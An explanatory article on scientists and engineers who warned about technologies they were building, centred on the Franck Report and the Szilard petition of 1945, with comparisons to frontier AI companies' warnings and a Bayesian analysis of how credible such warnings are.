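# Scientists and engineers who warned about technologies they were building

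## What counts as a builder's warning and how it can be judged

A builder's warning is a statement by people developing a technology that it could do grave harm. Since 1945, people working on powerful new technologies have several times warned the world in this way. Physicists who built the first atomic bombs argued over how to use them and then campaigned to bring atomic energy under control. In the 1970s, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). In the 2020s, founders and employees of companies that make frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) told governments and the public that such models could cause a catastrophe.

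Listeners tend to trust a builder's warning either more, because builders know the technology from the inside, or less, because builders have careers, budgets and sometimes shares that depend on it. Both reactions are reasonable starting points, but neither is enough to judge a warning without the facts of the particular case.

### Builders, outsiders and whistleblowers

"Grave harm" needs a rough minimum, and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, provides one. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The atomic scientists feared much greater harm than this. Complaints that a product is unreliable don't meet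 the threshold.

An outsider's warning comes from someone who does not work on the technology, such as a philosopher, a journalist or a scientist in another field. Outsiders can be as expert as builders and as likely to be right, but they usually have not seen the unpublished results, and they lose less if the work stops. People who have quit are a borderline case, and it makes sense to treat them as builders when their warnings draw on what they learned before they left.

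A builder's warning differs from whistleblowing. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who tries to stop what they justifiably believe to be serious wrongdoing there by passing on information about it to someone they have no authority to contact. A builder's warning need not involve wrongdoing or unauthorised contact. Everyone on the project may be following the rules, and the danger may come from the project succeeding. The builder may be warning the appropriate official, and may run the organisation.

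A builder's warning can also be whistleblowing. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this protection as covering disclosures of substantial dangers to public safety as well as violations of the law. An engineer in such a job who warns of a dangerous capability is therefore protected as a whistleblower even if the capability breaks no rule.

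### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs. It began partly with a warning. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that an "extremely powerful bomb" might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, and after the United States entered the war the Army took over the work under Brigadier General Leslie Groves.

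The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago was smaller but matters more to the history of warnings. The American Institute of Physics' *Manhattan Project* gives 2 December 1942 as the date when the lab's experimental reactor produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

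In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used personnel records to show that the project's workforce peaked at 125,310. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war. Los Alamos accounted for a couple of thousand people at most. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, and only a small group of politicians knew what the money was for.

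Very few of the workers knew either. Groves insisted on compartmentalisation, so people learned only what their own task required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors. Everyone signed a pledge of silence. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes a partial exception, the weekly colloquia Oppenheimer held at Los Alamos, where scientists with the highest clearance could discuss the whole problem, though only on site. Information still leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its figure from the project's declassified history, which counts investigations into unauthorised disclosures.

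Under these rules, a worried physicist in 1945 could not lawfully take his concerns to Congress, the newspapers or the voters. He could write to his superiors and hope they passed the paper up the chain of command, which is why the Franck Report of June 1945 began as a secret memorandum.

### What a frontier AI company does

A frontier AI company trains very large models on specialised chips and sells access to them to businesses and the public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Anthropic's accounts are the easiest to examine because it filed to list its shares on Nasdaq in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of that year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion over the same six months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945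 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

The commitments ahead are much larger, so the company has to keep selling. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counts at least $269 billion owed for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell Anthropic's models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

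Anthropic's legal form makes its warnings harder to judge. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters put to stockholders, the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, can warn the public whenever he chooses, and he also helps control the technology he is warning about, which no Met Lab physicist did.

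### Five questions

The same five questions can be put to a physicist in 1945 and to a chief executive in 2026:

- Was the warning accurate?
- Was it sincere?
- Did the warners know more than others about the point at issue?
- What did they ask for, and who could grant it?
- What did speaking cost or gain them?

The accuracy of a warning is hard to judge. Builders usually make several claims at once (that a device will work, that rivals will copy it, that a war will follow), and some can prove true while others fail. Many warnings are about what could happen. If a builder puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten and no disaster comes, the estimate may still have been a good one. A warning can also look foolish later because people heeded it and prevented the harm.

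The best evidence of a warner's sincerity is private, such as letters, minutes and what the warner did when nobody was watching. Audiences rarely have it, so they guess at motives. *Controversy matters*, a study of how people judge scientists who take public positions, describes an earlier experiment in which members of the public thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only presented findings, and more so when the scientist argued for a solution. Even a sincere warner should therefore expect some suspicion. *Controversy matters* treats these guesses about motive as an important influence on trust.

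A builder's knowledge has to be judged claim by claim. A Met Lab chemist knew more about plutonium than almost anyone, but he knew roughly as much as a newspaper reader about whether Japan's cabinet was close to surrender. Compartmentalisation also kept him ignorant of much of the bomb project. Similarly, an AI researcher may have seen test results that no outsider has seen, but have no special insight into how labour markets or foreign governments will respond.

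How seriously to take the warners' account of the remedy depends on what they asked for, and especially on whether they could have done it themselves. The biologists who proposed a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) before the Asilomar conference of 1975 could begin with their own laboratories, while the Chicago physicists needed the President to act. AI companies fall in between. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not undertake pacing alone, where pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It wants most of the necessary steps to bind the whole industry. That may be a sound judgment about competition or a convenient one, and the request alone is not enough to tell which.

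People who speak up risk anything from embarrassment to prison. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that organisations often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, treatment harsh enough to raise the question of whether speaking up is more than duty requires. Builders who accuse nobody may be treated less harshly. They may even gain attention, research money or a say in how officials write the rules. Critics of AI companies worry in particular about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. It helps to check which companies the rules burden. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" under SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million. Duties that fall only on the biggest firms are hard to explain as a plot against small ones, although big firms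 can still lobby to keep those duties mild.

Neither a warner's self-interest nor a warner's sincerity settles whether a warning is correct. In 1939 and 1940, physicists in several countries told their governments that fission might have military uses and asked for support for more research. The warning was correct, although it also benefited their own field. American and British scientists also feared that Germany might be ahead of them, and Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, calls the American belief in a race authentic at the time. But the race was largely imaginary. German army officials reviewed the question in early 1942 and decided against a major effort, settling for a fairly small reactor programme.

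### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker if believed, and people usually give it more credit for that reason. American courts apply the same idea in an exception to their general exclusion of hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) allows such a statement when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement, "when made", was so contrary to the speaker's financial, property or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The drafters reasoned that people do not make statements that harm themselves unless they are satisfied, for good reason, that the statements are true.

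Three features of the law carry over well to builders. The first is that a remark gains credibility from the personal harm the speaker could foresee when making it, so a punishment that came as a surprise adds little.

The setting also affects whether a statement counts as against the speaker's interest. The drafters observed that a suspect in custody who confesses and names an accomplice may be trying to please the police, while the same words spoken to an acquaintance would easily qualify. Anthropic's prospectus raises the same difficulty. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that the company warns in the prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Telling a customer this would look harmful to the company's interests. But companies must disclose material risks in a prospectus, and disclosure helps protect them from investors' lawsuits, so leaving the warning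 out could harm the company more than including it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down.

Finally, under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), judges apply the test separately to each remark in a long statement. Suppose a chief executive announces that AI could kill a great many people and that his own company is the one most likely to build it safely. The first claim might deter customers and invite regulation. The second is advertising, and the first does not make it more credible. Even the first may not hurt the company on balance if talk of danger also makes the product sound powerful, as critics of such warnings charge.

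### A worked example

Bayes' rule puts a number on how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the builder warns". Then

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

Every number that follows is invented. The listener starts out giving the danger a 10% chance of being real.

In the first case, the builder also benefits from giving a warning, and would give one with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it were not. The warning then raises the listener's probability of danger only from 10% to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.45), or about 11.8%.

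A builder who stands to lose by warning might warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. After such a warning, the probability that the danger is real is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.027), or about 52.6%. This builder keeps quiet about most real dangers, but the warning is still much stronger evidence than the profitable one, because its strength depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 10 here and 1.2 for the profitable warning.

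The effect of silence is less intuitive, but it lowers the probability only a little. The probability falls from 10% to about 8.2% if the builder who benefits from warnings says nothing, and to about 7.4% if the builder who is harmed by them says nothing.

The model leaves out a good deal, starting with doubt about its own inputs. It assumes that the listener knows how each builder behaves, which *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) calls complete trust. In the paper's example, a text message asking for money suggests trouble if it comes from a relative, but a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask. An unlikely message makes people doubt its source. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the costly warner has a hidden motive and really behaves like the profitable one. After the warning, the probability of danger is then only about 24%, and the probability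 of a hidden motive rises from 20% to about 69%.

The example also implicitly assumes that the builder knows something about the danger. Suppose a builder makes a great personal sacrifice to warn people but has no idea whether the danger is real, and so would warn with probability 0.3 either way. The listener's estimate of the danger should stay at exactly 10%. The sacrifice is evidence that the builder believes the warning, but it is evidence of danger only if the builder is more likely to believe in the danger when it is real.

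Counting signatures can overstate the evidence for a warning. Two independent builders who each warn at a personal sacrifice would raise the probability to about 92%. According to *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, sources are independent only if no source's report depends on what the others report. Colleagues who share a laboratory, read the same memorandum and sign the same letter do not meet that condition. If the second signs only because the first did, the listener should stay at 53%.

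Trust in a source and belief in its claims can also reinforce each other. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) analyses learners who judge testimony by its source and the source by its testimony. If they attend to only a narrow set of sources, the evidence for the claim and the evidence for trusting the source start to become the same. Someone who already fears AI may find Amodei credible because he warns of it, then fear it more because he is credible. A sceptic may likewise distrust him because of his warnings, then become more sceptical because they distrust him.

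Lastly, the model treats danger as either present or absent and leaves out what the warner wants done. A listener who arrives at 53% still does not know how bad the harm would be, or whether a moratorium, a treaty or a new law would make it less likely.

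## The Franck Report of June 1945

The Franck Report was a secret memorandum of 11 June 1945 in which seven scientists at the Met Lab warned the US government of a nuclear arms race and proposed a way to avoid one. They advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They thought the United States should first show the bomb to the world by exploding it somewhere uninhabited, then offer to give it up under international control by an authority with powers of inspection or ownership over atomic energy. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima eight weeks later.

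### Why the report came from Chicago

By the spring of 1945 the Met Lab had done most of what the Army wanted. Its scientists had built the first reactor, designed the plutonium reactors at Hanford and worked out how to extract the plutonium. Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bomb, but work at Chicago had slowed, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes scientists there beginning to think about the future. Germany's surrender on 8 May had also removed the reason many of them had joined. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that younger staff organised seminars on the bomb's consequences despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

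The immediate occasion came from Washington, where Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up the Interim Committee that spring to advise him on atomic policy in war and peace. It was called "interim" because Congress knew nothing about it. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as his alternate. The other members were the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman and soon became Secretary of State. Four physicists advised them as the Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who directed the Met Lab. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Panel was created partly to appease scientists who were uneasy about military use.

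The Committee and the Panel met on 31 May. According to Burr's (2005) summary of the notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. They also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists". On 1 June the Committee advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers writes that historians believe that Byrnes saw Truman later that day and that Truman then made the decision.

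Arthur Compton briefed his staff in Chicago on 2 June and invited their views, but accounts differ on how much he told them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the Committee's conclusions. Byers thinks he told senior staff that the Committee existed but not that it had advised using the bomb at once. If she is right, the Chicago scientists set out to influence a decision without knowing that officials had already made it.

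James Franck chaired the group that wrote the reply. He was a refugee from Germany, a Nobel laureate in physics and the head of the lab's chemistry division. The other six members were Leo Szilard, Glenn Seaborg, Eugene Rabinowitch, Donald Hughes, J. C. Stearns and J. J. Nickson. Seaborg had developed the first chemical process for extracting plutonium. Szilard had helped start the project and was now trying on his own to reach the President, while General Groves kept him under surveillance. Rabinowitch drafted the text in about a week, working partly from Franck's notes. He later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

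### The argument

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by saying that they did not presume to speak with authority on national or international policy. They wrote instead as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind had not heard of. They argued that science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it created but could not promise one this time, so protection would have to come from politics.

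The Franck Report then considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. It doubted that keeping the bomb secret would work, because British scientists already knew nearly as much as the Americans, the French could catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps "within a few years". After the war, the project's own scientists would also scatter to universities, where many would keep working on related problems.

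The Franck Report saw no more promise in cornering the world's uranium. Canada, Belgium and Britain controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land, and the report considered it reckless to assume that the country had no large reserves.

The remaining option was to win the race by building more and better bombs than anyone else. The Franck Report argued that a larger stockpile does not prevent a surprise attack and may tempt a frightened rival to strike first. It estimated that a bomb holding 20 kilograms of fissile material, of which 6% actually split, would equal about 20,000 tons of TNT and could destroy some 3 square miles of a city. (Splitting one kilogram releases the energy of roughly 17,000 tons, so the estimate for 1.2 kilograms is about right.) Within ten years, bombs weighing less than a ton might each destroy more than 10 square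 miles. A country that set aside ten tons of atomic explosive could then hope to wreck 500 square miles or more, and it would be easy to choose a hundred areas of five square miles in the United States whose loss would stagger the nation. The only defence the committee could think of, short of a treaty, was to scatter America's factories and city-dwellers across the country. The committee recognised how drastic this sounded and said it included the idea to show the alternative to an agreement.

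So everything depended on an international agreement. Franck and colleagues thought every great power would want one, because the Russians too would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. The obstacle was a lack of trust, so they cared greatly about how the world first learned of the bomb. They thought a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed instead demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, the wartime alliance against the Axis.

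The Franck Report left open the use of the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. It favored a demonstration only if an international agreement was within reach. Otherwise, it argued, the United States might do better to reveal nothing, because the American lead would grow for as long as rivals did not know whether the bomb worked. It acknowledged that, under secrecy, Congress might not pay for a weapon it had never seen work, and leaks could make other nations more suspicious.

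The Franck Report argued that a treaty on paper would not be enough, and it offered two rough designs for international control. In the first, resident inspectors would ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make bombs, which would also rule out nuclear power. The second would let countries produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept account of every pound of uranium mined. This would allow nuclear power but require more trust, because a country that broke away from the agreement could quickly turn its stocks into weapons.

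The Franck Report contains very little moral argument. It calls the bomb a means of "indiscriminate destruction" and compares it with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled and not used, but it mentions gas mainly as evidence of what the American public would tolerate. It makes the case for delay "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". The committee probably chose this approach for its readers, Stimson's advisers. They had to weigh American interests, and an argument from those interests was harder to dismiss as squeamishness.

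### The reply from Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. The scientists had broken no rule. The report was a numbered document, one of six copies, with a notice on its first page that showing it to unauthorised people was a crime.

Arthur Compton attached a covering memorandum that weakened the report before anyone in Washington had read it. He complained that the committee had mentioned neither the lives that using the bomb would probably save nor the danger that without such use the world would have "no adequate warning" of what another war would bring. Byers points out that the first complaint was wrong, since the committee had written that the loss of confidence abroad might outweigh the saving of American lives. The second has more merit, because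 the committee never considered whether an explosion in a desert would frighten governments as much as a ruined city. Byers reads the memorandum as an attempt to neutralise the report. Burr judges Compton less harshly, noting that he also urged Stimson to study the report.

Stimson's office asked the Scientific Panel for its view, and Oppenheimer signed the reply four days later. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) first advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China that the weapon might soon be ready and asking how they could all cooperate over it. The Panel then reported that its colleagues disagreed about the weapon's first use. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration. Others favoured military use to save American lives. They believed it would also improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing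 war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel sided with the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

*Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) points out that Franck wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for arms control after the war, whereas the Panel judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender. The Panel did mention the postwar argument, but only in one sentence and without analysis.

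The four physicists ended the Panel's reply by saying that they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about these problems, but had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised. They were indeed not experts on Japanese politics, and they had not seen the decoded Japanese cables that might have helped them judge whether a demonstration would persuade the Japanese government. The same was true of Franck's committee, which had made much the same admission at the start of its own report. Officials treated the two papers differently, however, and could cite the Panel's reply as the scientists' approval of a plan they already had.

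The four may not have been unanimous, either. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow wrote to Lawrence, recording Lawrence's earlier account that he had favoured a demonstration and debated it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied on 17 August, after Japan's surrender, that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes. He remembered that it was Oppenheimer who argued that only the destruction of a city would be convincing.

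On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. According to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945), this was to use the bomb "at the earliest opportunity", without warning, on a military installation or war plant next to homes or other buildings "most susceptible to damage". The Committee accepted one of the scientists' points and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the coming conference of allied leaders, which many on the project favoured whether or not they supported a demonstration. Bard, the Navy's member, changed his mind within a week and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan.

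Historians disagree about whether Stimson saw the report. According to Yoshida and von Hippel, he received it and turned to the Panel in response, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers it uncertain that he ever saw it. The best evidence is a memorandum of 26 June, included in Burr's collection, in which Harrison summarised the report's basic arguments for Stimson. So Stimson had at least the gist of it, five days after his Committee had decided. Nobody appears to have asked Truman to choose between a demonstration and an attack. According to a Publishers Weekly review, Wellerstein argues in his 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman received partial and misleading information and believed the target would be purely military.

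Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, writes that the bombings might not have happened had the administration heeded the seven scientists. That is true, but they had little chance of persuading it. The historian Barton Bernstein, whose work Burr cites, finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Bush and Conant had already warned Stimson of an arms race in September 1944 and called for international inspection. The report added the claim that a surprise attack would spoil the chance of international control, which officials rejected. In Chicago, Rabinowitch felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

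### Could a demonstration have worked?

The Interim Committee had discussed a demonstration of the bomb over lunch on 31 May. Members objected that the bomb might fail in front of observers, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area, and that a warning would take away the shock of the first attack.

Yoshida and von Hippel tried to work out what Japan's leaders would have seen of a demonstration. A night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, need not have damaged anything on land. But the fireball would have been brightest about a second and a half after detonation and faded to a tenth of that by eight seconds, so few officials would have happened to be looking, and by morning there would have been nothing to inspect. A bomb on forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the capital would have been more persuasive, because the flash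 would have been visible from the city and the blast would have left burned and flattened trees over an area 3 kilometres wide.

Von Hippel and Yoshida think a demonstration over the forest would "possibly" have had as much effect as the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those cities were 700 and 950 kilometres from Tokyo, and Japan's military leaders played down the first reports. Von Hippel is not a neutral judge, because he is Franck's grandson, as *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) mentions. But he and Yoshida also question the argument that mattered most to Franck. Given Stalin's paranoia, they doubt that a demonstration and an offer of international control would have prevented the arms race. They also doubt that holding back would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of the two cities did. Compton had made a similar argument in June 1945.

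Whether dropping a bomb on a forest would have ended the war depends largely on why Japan surrendered. Many historians, notably Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, give more weight to the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria than to the atomic bombs. Others, such as Richard Frank, consider the bombs more important. If Hasegawa is right, a bomb on a forest would probably not have ended the war, because the bombs on two cities did not do so by themselves. His account would also weaken the case for bombing the cities.

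Using one bomb for a demonstration would have meant a delay of only a week or two, since a third bomb would have been ready by about 18 August and the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. A harder problem is that if the demonstration failed, the United States would have had to drop the bomb on a city after announcing to the world that it was holding back a uniquely terrible weapon. Szilard himself came to think the demonstration irrelevant. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, he said that ending a war by threatening violence was just as immoral as ending it by using violence, and that the government should have negotiated.

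### The censored release of 1946

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Manhattan Project to declassify the report. By then he was editing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the Chicago scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the officer who passed the request on. The officer noted that most of the information was already public, so he believed the purpose was to show that scientists had "recognized and discussed" the political and social problems before the bombings.

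He was very likely right about the motive, and what the scientists wanted to show was true. Their wish for credit in 1946 is also little evidence that they were insincere in June 1945, when they were writing in secret for a handful of officials.

The Army agreed to the release on condition of eight changes. Some were technical. Censors removed references to thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material, probably because Groves had been trying in secret to buy up the world's supply. They also cut "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand", which Wellerstein suspects was meant to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb. Other cuts protected no secret that he can identify. The censors took out the statement that the way the world first learned of the bomb would be of "great, perhaps fateful importance", and they softened a remark that the decision should not be left to "military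 tacticians alone". They inked over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, from an original in the National Archives. In it the committee feared that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany". (He is unsure only of the word "nascent".)

The *Bulletin* printed the censored text on 1 May 1946, and the broadcaster Raymond Swing gave it national airplay, according to Bunk's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*

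### The forecasts and what happened

The report became famous for forecasting, fairly accurately, that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Spies had given it the design of the Nagasaki bomb, a kind of help the committee left out of its reasoning, but the committee was right that secrecy would not hold for long. Stimson soon agreed. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) records him telling the cabinet that "the secret will give itself away".

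The committee did worse at predicting the power of the bomb itself. The original report put a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence". The test in New Mexico reached about that size five weeks after the committee finished writing, and the Nagasaki bomb did so again in August, with about 6 kilograms of plutonium rather than the report's 20. Most readers would not know of the mistake because it is absent from the edited text, reproduced in FAS's *The "Franck Report"* (1945), where the same passage begins "At present". Wellerstein could not establish who made such changes. The error matters because the committee had doubted that the first bombs, being small and inefficient, could break Japan's will to resist. Los Alamos designed the bombs, and compartmentalisation may well have kept Chicago from knowing how powerful they would be.

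The Franck Report also underestimated how destructive the bombs would become. It expected that, within a decade, a single bomb could destroy more than 10 square miles. The American test of 1 March 1954 released about fourteen megatons, 700 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb, and left an area of total destruction about twelve miles across, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. That is more than 100 square miles, although the device weighed far more than the one ton the report had assumed. The arms race it warned of did follow. The report thought the Soviet Union might draw even in eight to ten years, but in 1955 the Soviet stockpile was still a small fraction of the American one.

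The revulsion at home that the scientists predicted largely failed to appear at first. American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026) says that American consciences were settled in the immediate aftermath, and that the public believed the bomb had ended the war and saved hundreds of thousands of American lives. The arms race has also not yet led to the nuclear war the scientists thought likely.

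The Franck Report based its advice on the claim that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons. This is the report's hardest claim to check. The postwar negotiations over control did fail, but Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943, and Stalin had reasons to want one regardless of how the Americans used theirs.

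## The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll of July 1945

The Szilard petition asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Leo Szilard wrote it at the Met Lab in early July 1945, after the Franck Report, which he had helped write, failed to change minds in Washington. Seventy people in Chicago signed the final text of 17 July. Officials in Washington filed it as a secret document, and Truman never saw it. The lab also polled 150 of its scientists that month on how the United States should use the bomb, and people have since quoted the results to support opposite conclusions.

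### Szilard before 1945

Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, as a refugee from Germany living in London. He had read in the newspapers that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* quotes Szilard's account. While waiting at a traffic light, he realised that if an element's atoms each released two neutrons when split by one, a large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction, though he did not yet know which element would do this.

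Szilard patented the idea and urged other physicists to keep such work secret. Britain's leading physicists thought his scheme unworkable, and the mechanisms he then had in mind would not have worked. According to Physics Today (1976), they also suspected he wanted the patents for money.

Uranium turned out to be the element Szilard needed. He drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt and later became the Met Lab's chief physicist. At first he wanted the work to go faster. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes a January 1944 letter in which he urged Vannevar Bush to speed it up and argued that the bomb had to be used in the current war, because otherwise the public would never grasp its power or accept the sacrifices that peace would require.

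The Scientific Panel made a similar argument in June 1945, but by then Szilard had changed his mind. The petition gives the defeat of Germany as the reason for speaking out, since the scientists no longer had to fear a German atomic bomb. Germany's defeat explains why he lost his sense of urgency, but it does not rebut his 1944 argument, which was about keeping the peace after the war.

### The visit to Byrnes

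In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum arguing that international control was essential because America itself was vulnerable to atomic attack. Einstein gave him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, before the two could meet. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes instead, and on 28 May he visited Byrnes at home in Spartanburg, South Carolina, with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky of the Met Lab. The Interim Committee, on which Byrnes sat, discussed the bomb's use three days later.

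Szilard recalled that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe, and that Byrnes worried about what Congress would say if the project had nothing to show for its $2 billion. Szilard thought that brandishing the bomb would bring on an arms race, and he left the house deeply depressed. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and his wish to help make policy had made a bad impression on him. Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Both men wrote their accounts years later, when each had a reputation to defend, but they agree that the meeting was a failure.

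### From the draft to the final text

Szilard then turned to his colleagues. In the draft of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He wrote that Americans had condemned Germany's bombing of English cities but were now bombing Japan's cities in the same way, and that atomic bombs would take the world much further down this path. The draft, which fifty-nine people signed, ended by asking Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war".

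In his covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard wrote that he thought the petition had little chance of changing events, but he wanted a large number of scientists on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. He noted that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest could have cost those Germans their lives. The Chicago scientists, he added, risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

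Some colleagues objected to the wording, so Szilard rewrote it. In the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he dropped the phrase "annihilation of cities" and the comparison with German bombing. He added a warning that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, American and foreign cities would be in constant danger of sudden destruction. He argued that America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint", and that ignoring this obligation would make it harder for the country to bring the weapons under control later.

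He now asked that the United States not use atomic bombs in the war unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, he asked that Truman himself decide whether to use the bombs, in light of the moral responsibilities involved.

Accounts differ on how much Szilard conceded when he revised the petition. Compton claimed that the draft rejected any use of the bomb and that, to win signatures, Szilard had to approve its use after a warning. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, counters that both versions left room for an atomic attack if Japan refused published terms, and he considers the changes mostly a matter of tone. He is right about the body of the draft, but its closing request, the part Truman would have had to grant or refuse, contained no such exception. In the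 final version, Szilard moved the exception into the request.

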